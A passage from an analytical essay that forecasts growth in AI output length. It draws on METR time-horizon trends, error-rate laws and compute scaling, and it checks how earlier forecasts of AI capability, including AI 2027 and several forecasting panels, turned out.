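Halving the hazard rate throughout a task doubles every horizon only when the hazard rate is constant, although Ord wrote in 2025 that it does so whatever the shape of the curve. Under a Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6, halving the hazard rate multiplies every horizon by 2 to the power 1/0.6, or about 3.2, and cutting it by about a third doubles them. Useful lengths would therefore grow faster than Razied's rule predicts if hazard rates fall within a task, but the ordinary doubling rule still holds if the low *k* comes from mixing easy and hard tasks.

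Individual models can depart from the pattern. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) reported that on the older suite, the model had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. The ratio between the two horizons is nearly 11, compared with 3.1 for a constant hazard rate and 6.6 for *k* at 0.6. Ord had expected this model to have a value of *k* closer to that of humans and was puzzled when the fit gave an ordinary one.

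Progress on real work at OpenAI has also been uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

A logistic curve through the two figures for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and one through the two for October gives 2.2 hours. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, which is close to METR's trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, especially for tasks much shorter than those measured, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved.

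Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar conclusion from these and other company data. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. On METR's chart, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is about four hours. A customer who needs 80% reliability on untidy work should therefore not expect the task lengths that METR measures on tidy tasks, or assume that the lengths for untidy work are growing as quickly.

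### The gap between loss and task length

The rise from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours is a factor of 206, or 7.7 doublings. If each doubling took 90 times the compute, as the derivation from the scaling law implies, the rise would have required about 10¹⁵ times as much compute. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute are about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so Claude Opus 4.6 would have needed about 2 × 10⁴⁰, which is more than the 10⁴⁰ Barnett considered a hard upper bound for transformative AI.

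Actual growth was much smaller. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as estimated earlier, it rises about 2,700-fold in the 35 months between the two models. If each doubling of task length requires 90 times as much compute, this is enough for 1.8 doublings, which would raise GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to about 12 minutes.

More favourable assumptions do not close the gap. The corrected scaling law, which requires 49 times the compute per doubling, predicts about 14 minutes. If the hazard rate falls over the course of a task, with *k* = 0.6, each halving of the loss increases task length more, and the original law predicts about 27 minutes.

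If growth in effective compute had produced the entire rise in task length, each doubling would have required only about 2.8 times as much effective compute. A forecaster who uses the 90-fold figure to predict task length will therefore be far too pessimistic, unless whatever produced the other six doublings stops working.

Some of the gap may come from the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for models and compared this with how long it takes people. Difficulty rises steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. About three of the 7.7 doublings since GPT-4 fall within the 2-to-30-minute range. The remaining 4.6, from 30 minutes to 12 hours, would require about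 a billion times the compute under the 90-fold rule.

### What else drove the rise

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the rise in task length mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Each of these can increase the length of tasks that models can complete, even if pretraining loss does not fall.

Correcting errors can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model completes. Effective compute explains a factor of about 3.4 of the 206-fold increase in task length from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, which leaves a factor of about 60. If repairing errors alone explained the rest, Claude Opus 4.6 would have to repair about 98% of the errors that would have ruined GPT-4's work. That is a high share, but errors are easier to repair in programming than in most tasks, because a model can run its program,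 read the error message and try again.

Task length also depends on whether a model can write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without this written reasoning, also called chain of thought (CoT). Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This figure is rough because the tasks were different from METR's and the model solved nearly all of them. Still, it is far below the 12 hours measured for an older model that could reason in writing and use tools, which suggests that much of the rise in task length depends on the text and actions that come before the final answer.

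Reinforcement learning teaches models to use thinking and tools well, and it works best when a program can check the result. METR's tasks can be checked this way, so its chart may show the effect of reinforcement learning at its strongest.

This source of growth may weaken. While reinforcement learning used a small share of a developer's compute, the developer could scale it up many times without a much larger budget. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as total compute. For this reason, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post on the January table, predicted that the trend would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

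AI systems may also be speeding up their own development. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic's internal index of model ability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. As of October 2026, METR attributed most of this acceleration to help from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

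Outsiders can't easily check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Whatever its cause, the acceleration came too late to account for most of the rise since 2023.

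### From human hours to tokens

Forecasting output length from METR's trend requires converting human hours into tokens. The Bun port described earlier provides a rough rate. The finished program had about 7.8 million tokens, and Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed a year to write it. At 2,000 working hours a year each, that is 6,000 hours, which gives about 1,300 tokens an hour. At this rate, GPT-4's 3.5 minutes correspond to about 76 tokens and Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 16,000.

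The rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If we count all 690 million tokens that the agents wrote, instead of only those in the finished program, the rate is 115,000 tokens per hour of the engineers' estimated time. At that rate, 12 hours correspond to 1.4 million tokens.

The engineers in Sumner's estimate also knew the program well, whereas METR counts the hours a newcomer would need, such as a freelance contractor who has never seen the project. Naam says an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If so, an hour on METR's scale could be as little as six minutes for such an engineer, and the 12 hours could correspond to as few as 1,600 tokens.

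The port is also a poor match for METR's tasks because agents could translate most of its files separately. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, much of the port was many short tasks, so its 6,000 hours are weak evidence of how much text a single long task produces.

A steady conversion rate also holds only if the amount of text grows in proportion to task length. METR's example of a typical long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Such work may produce little text. If the amount of text grew only as the square root of human time, the 206-fold rise in task length since GPT-4 would make outputs about 14 times as long.

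## Projecting to tens and hundreds of thousands of tokens

Suppose a model can write 10,000-token reports that readers accept half the time. That length is near the middle of the plausible starting range for prose, 3,000 to 30,000 tokens. A tenfold gain, or 3.3 doublings, would bring the model to 100,000 tokens, the length of a fairly short novel. A hundredfold gain, or 6.6 doublings, would bring it to a million.

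### How long the wait would be

The table multiplies those doublings by each of the doubling times that measurements or scaling laws suggest. The waits are arithmetic, not published forecasts.

| Doubling time | Basis | Wait for 100,000 tokens | Wait for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's task lengths since 2024 | 10 months | 19 months |
| 4 months | Later accounts of METR's trend | 13 months | 27 months |
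| 7 months | METR's original trend since 2019 | 23 months | 47 months |
| 370 days | Tasks without written reasoning | 3.4 years | 6.7 years |
| 1.7 years | Pretraining, with better algorithms | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| 2.8 years | Pretraining, more compute only | 9 years | 19 years |

If the projection starts at the end of 2026, models reach a million tokens sometime between the summer of 2028 and 2045. A model that actually starts at 3,000 tokens needs another 1.7 doublings to reach each target, which adds seven months if length doubles every four months and almost five years if it doubles every 2.8 years.

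METR's doubling times apply to tokens only if longer tasks produce proportionally more text and models improve at writing prose as quickly as they improve at programming. If the amount of text grows only as the square root of task time, the four-month doubling time becomes eight months, and tenfold and hundredfold increases in length take 27 and 53 months.

A tenfold gain on Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon would be 120 hours, so the trend would have to continue well beyond the tasks it was measured on. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian put the longest available tasks at 30 hours and thought it would be difficult to go further, although METR has since added much longer ones. Nobody has measured how difficulty grows once a task takes a human more than a day, so they drew a hypothetical curve for how it might. Time horizons will grow faster than the trend if a month-long task is barely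 harder for a model than a week-long one, and more slowly if it is much harder.

The 370-day doubling time comes from *Think Fast* (2026), which estimated the time horizons of models that had to answer without written reasoning. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across types of task. When the test also included tasks with several turns and tools, the overall doubling time fell to 319 days, with an uncertainty range of 155 to 612. Leading models now think before they write, so a year per doubling is probably too slow for them. But a model that thinks and then writes 100,000 tokens probably writes most sentences without thinking about each one, so the 370-day figure may be more accurate for errors in those sentences.

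The two pretraining figures are based on the assumptions that errors which ruin an output fall in proportion to the loss and that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Fogelson and colleagues point out that this growth in compute can last only while revenue rises fast enough to pay for it.

Limits on training time could also slow this growth. Epoch AI found that training runs for leading models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027. If developers did not then compensate with more chips, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the doubling time would rise from 2.8 to 3.5 years.

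According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest training runs can grow faster than that only by taking a rising share of the world's chips. If they grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithms did not improve, each doubling would take 4.9 years and a tenfold gain would take 16 years.

### The same progress under different error laws

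METR's doubling times already describe length, so they include the effect of whatever law connects errors to length. The pretraining figures describe the error rate, so the waits in the table depend on the basic rule for converting it to length, and other laws give very different results.

Over 5.5 years, the error rate falls tenfold if it halves every 1.7 years, and about fourfold if it halves every 2.8 years. The next table shows the 50% length after 5.5 years for a model that starts at 10,000 tokens. For the accuracy cliff, the text is divided into 100 steps of 100 tokens each.

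| Error law | Error rate halves every 2.8 years | Error rate halves every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy cliff, *a* = 1.02 | 15,000 | 18,500 |
| Stretched exponential, γ = 2 | 20,000 | 32,000 |
| Basic rule | 39,000 | 100,000 |
| Key tokens grow as the square root of length | 150,000 | 1 million |

Under the basic rule, the faster rate of progress makes the final length 2.6 times as long. At that faster rate, replacing the accuracy cliff with the square-root law makes the final length 54 times as long. Slow progress under the square-root law also gives a longer final length than fast progress under the basic rule. Measuring how success falls with length in one kind of text would therefore improve the forecast more than another estimate of the doubling time.

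The shortcut formula of Hou and colleagues gives a slightly larger gain for the cliff than their full curve does. Under the shortcut, a tenfold fall in the error rate always adds ln(10)/ln(*a*) steps, which is 116 steps, or 11,600 tokens, when *a* is 1.02. Solving the full curve at the 50% threshold gives 85 extra steps for the first tenfold fall and 95 for the next. An error rate a hundred times lower therefore takes the model to just 28,000 tokens, compared with a million under the basic rule.

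The value of *a* is the weakest part of this calculation because Hou and colleagues fitted it to letters, digits and Pauli symbols, and a paragraph of 100 tokens may behave quite differently. Across their fitted range of 1.003 to 1.10, a tenfold fall in the error rate increases the useful output length from 10,000 tokens to between 12,000 and 40,000, which is less than half the length that the basic rule predicts.

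The square-root law has less support. *Beyond Exponential Decay* offers it as one of several possibilities. To support its general approach, the paper cites a study in which models performed steadily for a long stretch and then suddenly got worse. But if the number of key tokens grows as the square root of length, success falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The study's results look more like the accuracy cliff, which implies much shorter outputs.

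Where voting works, it can make the reliable length grow faster than any of these laws as error rates fall. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to be accepted, cutting the model's own error rate tenfold makes the reliable length about a thousand times as long. But reports can rarely be split into steps that suit this method.

### The same projection at 99% reliability

Customers who need higher reliability wait longer for the same output length. Under the basic rule, a model that can write 10,000 tokens at a 50% success threshold can write only about 145 at 99%. If length doubles every four months, the length at 99% reaches 1,450 tokens after 13 months, 10,000 after two years and 100,000 after just over three years. If each doubling takes 2.8 years, reaching 10,000 tokens at 99% takes 17 years.

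At 99%, the error laws also change places. In this table, each law again gives a 50% length of 10,000 tokens today.

| Error law | 99% length today | After a tenfold fall in the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy cliff, *a* = 1.02 | 880 | 4,400 |
| Stretched exponential, γ = 2 | 1,200 | 3,800 |
| Basic rule | 145 | 1,450 |
| Key tokens grow as the square root of length | 2 | 210 |

The accuracy cliff predicts the shortest outputs at 50% success but, after the improvement, the longest at 99%. Under the cliff, few outputs fail until they are long. Under the square-root law, success falls slowly with length, so a model that succeeds half the time at 10,000 tokens must fail occasionally at very short lengths. The law gives a 99% length of two tokens, which isn't believable. This suggests that it cannot hold for short texts, even if it holds for long ones.

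Some customers have a less strict requirement, such as the same request working four times in a row. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which this requirement shortened the 50% time horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4. Making up that loss takes about five months if horizons double every four months. If the hazard rate were constant and the same for every task, the horizon would have shortened by a factor of four. The loss is smaller because a model tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given task.

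### Published projections to 2030

The main published projections for these years are of task length rather than tokens. A common milestone is a software task that takes a person one month, or 167 working hours. That is about 220,000 tokens at the very rough conversion rate from the Bun port.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave an 80% confidence interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 for the first model that can complete month-long software tasks. It assumed that the trend since 2019 would continue and that results on test tasks would carry over to real work. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continues instead, the date could be as early as the start of 2027.

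In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) project task length using a doubling time of 129 days, based on models released since 2023. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, task length would reach a working month in mid-2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028. They study whether companies will build software instead of buying it, and they stress that the projection is an extrapolation and does not forecast what customers will do.

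*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) keeps the seven-month doubling time and uses an 80% threshold. It concludes that by 2030 AI will be roughly 200 times more capable than GPT-5 and 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4. Those multiples describe task length, and a model that can finish a task 200 times as long is not 200 times better overall. They are also very sensitive to the doubling time. If it were four months, the multiple over GPT-5 would be about 10,000 by January 2030.

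#### A slowdown in compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the most pessimistic of these projections. In its model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments that use compute. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in the model means that the two rates are proportional. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

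They then used OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which compute grows at about the past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models are then projected to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, they reach month-long tasks seven years later than under the simple trend. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter when the slowdown begins, so more of its growth happens at the slower rate.

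A similar slowdown would delay long outputs more if growth had been slower beforehand. If the growth rate halves at the end of 2028 after a seven-month doubling time, the million-token output slips by almost two years, from late 2030 to the autumn of 2032. After a four-month doubling time, it slips by less than three months, because most of the growth needed to reach a million tokens has already happened by then.

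Whitfill and colleagues tested their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as a power law, with some levelling off among the largest models. They estimated many of the horizons from other benchmarks and do not consider the evidence decisive.

For OpenAI's models, each doubling of the time horizon came with about a doubling of the company's total research compute, far less than the 90-fold increase that the scaling law implies. But reinforcement learning, better algorithms and other advances over those years also contributed to the longer time horizons, so the comparison does not show what more pretraining alone would achieve.

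The model also assumes that compute, not researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. This rules out AI systems speeding up their own development without more chips. If METR is right that AI already accelerates research at Anthropic, the projected delays may be too long.

### Limits that no error rate captures

#### Room, price and speed

An output of 100,000 tokens fits within today's usual output limit, with a little room for thinking, but an output of a million tokens does not. If output limits keep doubling every ten and a half months, as they have since GPT-4, they would reach a million tokens in mid-2029. A model whose useful output length doubles every four months would need that limit a few months earlier.

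Price is a smaller obstacle. At the price given earlier for Claude Opus 5, a million-token draft costs $12.50, so a customer who discards half the drafts pays $25 on average for a good one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

Prices may not keep falling so quickly. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. If the shortage lasts, providers could reasonably prefer many short responses to a few very long ones.

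Long outputs also take time. At the speed Anthropic gives for its longest batch outputs, a million tokens would take more than three hours. Standard models compare each new token with all earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes a system that reduces this work by looking up only the 1,000 or so most relevant tokens in a context of 128,000, while recovering more than 90% of the attention a full comparison would give.

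#### Training and checking

Developers need long examples to teach a model to write long outputs, and they need to know which examples are good. A person takes about five hours to read a text of 100,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning may require scores for thousands of attempts, and reading 1,000 attempts of that length would take 5,000 hours. A program can score code in minutes, but for reports and novels a developer has to rely on another model's judgment or on a few human readers.

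Customers also have trouble checking long outputs. Reading a million tokens once takes 50 hours, even without checking any facts, and an output that nobody has time to check is useful only to customers who can tolerate its errors. Malo and colleagues include verification, maintenance and failures among the costs of building software with agents, and they leave open whether better agents reduce any of these costs. In one case they describe, a physicist supervising a coding agent found an invalid physical calculation in a program that had passed its numerical tests.

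Length can itself be a fault. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) compares models' answers to simple questions with the shortest sufficient answer and counts the extra characters. It cites earlier findings that training on human preferences and tests judged by a model can reward longer answers even when they are no better. A developer who rewards length could therefore increase output length without increasing useful output length.

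#### Splitting the work

Customers may not want single outputs of a million tokens. a16z's *The State of AI*, an investment firm's account of how people use the model marketplace OpenRouter, reports that the fastest-growing use is multi-step work, in which a model plans, calls tools and revises. Prompts are getting longer and sessions have more turns. The Bun port was also done in many steps.

Under the basic rule, splitting a text into parts doesn't make it more reliable, because the chance that every part is right equals the chance that the whole is right. Splitting helps only if errors become more frequent as a response gets longer. With an accuracy cliff at *a* = 1.02, writing the text in two separate halves raises the 50% length from 10,000 tokens to about 15,500. To match that in one response, a model would need an error rate almost five times lower.

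Hou and colleagues tested splitting the work into parts on Pauli string problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% length rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash gained much less because it often made mistakes when joining the parts. Even when every part was right, it combined two parts correctly only 82% of the time and three parts 76% of the time.

The chapters of a novel depend on one another much more than the symbols in a Pauli string do. In the AgentWrite test, quality fell when GPT-4o could not see the earlier paragraphs. So a model that writes a novel in parts still has to read what it has already written, including any mistakes.

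## How earlier forecasts of AI capability turned out

It is too early to check projections to 2030, but many forecasts from 2021 to 2025 can now be checked. They concern test scores, task lengths and the pace of AI research rather than output lengths in tokens. Forecasters underestimated what models could do more often than they overestimated it. The main overestimates came from people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years.

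### The 2023 claims about long outputs

In the spring of 2023, LeCun and Razied argued that errors would build up and doom autoregressive models. Neither gave a length or a date, so nobody can score the claim numerically. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes the closest either came to a number, Razied's remark that halving the error rate would be "a truly outstanding feat". From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 50% time horizon doubled every 4.6 months on average. If the time horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, developers halved the error rate with each doubling.

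LeCun also thought that only a major redesign could fix the problem. In 2023, a GPT-4 response had to fit within 8,192 tokens. Three years later, agents that still wrote one token at a time produced the Rust version of Bun, which is about 7.8 million tokens long. They used a compiler and tests to catch their errors.

Razied made a more specific prediction about the remedy, that a large enough record of models' mistakes and their corrections was "unlikely to ever exist". Razied imagined people going through every physics book ever written and correcting a model's continuations.

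Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at a task, made most of that record unnecessary. If the model makes a mistake and corrects it during a successful attempt, training strengthens the correction too, even though no person wrote it. The attempts contain the model's own mistakes, so they don't need to cover every mistake a model could make.

The reply post made part of this point in 2023, arguing that a model that corrects small deviations never reaches the large ones. A commenter on the post wrote that this was reinforcement learning, which had already worked for the Go program AlphaGo, and guessed that most desk work would need only hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

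LeCun was right about part of the remedy. According to the reply post, his slides proposed that machines learn by acting and getting feedback instead of by watching an expert. Developers moved toward learning from feedback but kept the autoregressive model.

The worry still applies where no program can check the attempts. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Razied had expected scientific papers to be among the hardest texts because researchers do their thinking in private. Models do lag on this kind of work, though this may be more because there is no quick test for a good paper than because public examples of that thinking are scarce. The collapse in accuracy on long mechanical tasks also shows that errors can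 still limit output length when a model has no tools.

### METR's trend

In 2025, METR extended a measured series to forecast that the 50% time horizon would keep doubling about every seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's announcement of the original results, explained that task length was worth measuring because agents seemed to fail more at stringing actions together than at single steps.

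Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. A doubling time of 207 days implied a horizon of 3.2 hours by the release of Claude Opus 4.6, just over eleven months later. METR measured about 12 hours, nearly four times the forecast. Even the lower end of the confidence interval, five hours, is well above the forecast.

How far the forecast missed depends on the starting model. The table applies the same doubling time to other models' horizons, taken from METR's January 2026 measurements.

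| Starting model | Its 50% horizon | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 2.0 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| o3 (April 2025) | 121 minutes | 5.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 6.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes | 6.8 hours |

All five forecasts are too low, but the last three fall inside the confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. A forecast starting from the newest model would have been off by less than a factor of two, partly because it covered only ten weeks.

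METR also changed its test suite in January 2026, after making the forecast. METR reported that the change cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new suite raised Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%. If it raised Claude Opus 4.6's by the same 55% as GPT-5's, the model's horizon on the old suite would have been about 7.7 hours, still more than twice the forecast of 3.2 hours.

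Comparing models on the old suite alone avoids mixing real growth with the effect of changing suites. On the earlier trend, the time horizon should have grown from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 2.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. The measured horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, so growth had sped up before the suite changed.

The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain the miss either, because models had passed it by February 2025. Their result suggests that growth should have been slower after that, but it was faster.

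METR also reported faster rates, which gave more accurate forecasts. In 2025 it mentioned a possible doubling time of four months, which gives about 7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, starting from the same 60 minutes. The 89-day doubling time from January 2026 gives 9.4 hours, starting from Claude Opus 4.5. This last test is the only one in which the forecaster would have known about the 2025 speed-up.

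People who study AI capabilities closely were surprised too. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, says that the employee's January 2026 forecasts for software engineering felt "much too conservative" only a month later. In January, the old trend had implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded the author's expectations, and that Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded them again after the author had raised them.

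A forecast from the year before had erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding it reasonably compelling that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce very rapid progress, with the 50% horizon reaching eight hours by August 2025. METR's figure for GPT-5 that month was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Models probably passed eight hours six months later, so the argument was right about a cause of growth but overestimated how quickly it would act.

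### Contests and panels

A panel gives a fairer test than a single forecast, because the organisers fix the questions in advance and record everyone's answers. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a panel from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years.

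Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The table compares the forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
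| Recognising deliberately altered images (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. They had predicted 52% on MATH for June 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. A model came within two points of that figure three years early. A separate group of experienced forecasters, whom Steinhardt paid about $2,500, had put 50% near the upper end of what they expected for 2026.

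The 50.3% score on MATH came from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text. Its developers published the result on the day the forecasts came due. Until then the best score was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, its participants would have overestimated progress.

In the next round, the results for June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared his July 2022 forecasts with those of several groups. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters included the MATH result in their range but again missed MMLU by a wide margin.

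Steinhardt also looked at a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute organised for AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on other subjects. The forecasts were for 2024, so he could judge them only provisionally. Before Minerva appeared, the superforecasters had given a 5% chance that the score on the MATH benchmark would exceed 55% in 2024. The actual score was already well above 55% by 2023. He ranked the experts above the superforecasters, and both above Hypermind, but based this on only two benchmarks.

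The same tournament included a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, most of them early in their AI careers. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of the year.

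| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

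The starting values make some forecasts look bolder than they were. OpenAI's o3 raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified around the time of the survey. On Cybench, some participants did not extend the existing trend, while others thought developers would hesitate to publish high hacking scores. The revenue forecasts were off partly because the starting figure used an outdated OpenAI number from August 2024. Even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, participants' growth rates would have given at most $19 billion.

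The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of 2026: 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest was 1.5 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

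Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December implies a doubling time of about 216 days, so the experts' median almost exactly matched METR's original seven-month trend, although METR had reported much faster growth in January. A four-month doubling time would have given about 6.4 hours. At the figure of about four hours quoted earlier, Claude Mythos Preview would be above all three medians.

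The panel also expected slow progress beyond 2026. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours at 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028. If models started from 3.1 hours in May 2026 and doubled that every seven months, they would reach eight hours in early 2027.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. In the scenario, AI systems take over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and are far beyond human ability by the end of that year. Its authors chose specific dates and numbers so that people could check them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said the timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He also acknowledged that so much detail makes any scenario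 less likely to come true.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 from the AI 2027 scenario. A grade of 100% means that progress kept pace with the scenario, and 50% means that it was half as fast. The overall grade was about 65%, so a year of progress in the scenario actually took about a year and a half.

| Prediction | Scenario | Reality |
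|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |

Weighting the 15 predictions equally, rather than averaging by category, raises the mean grade to 75% and the median to 84%. The authors preferred to average by category because seven of the predictions were about computing power, and they considered those less informative.

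A mistake in a graph also affected the result for time horizons. Measured 80% horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the scenario. The graph therefore made a nearly correct forecast look clearly too fast.

The worst grade was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research. One of the authors explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. They had not found that uplift was growing much more slowly than expected.

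#### The reversal of November 2026

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the study.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. In a forecast they had published less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

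The result is too uncertain to settle how accurate the scenario was. METR warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. It also warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, a return to the normal rate would look like acceleration.

Naam argues, however, that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents complete at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implies. OpenAI reports that the agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Whether progress is ahead of or behind the schedule in *AI 2027* therefore depends on which kind of task one counts.

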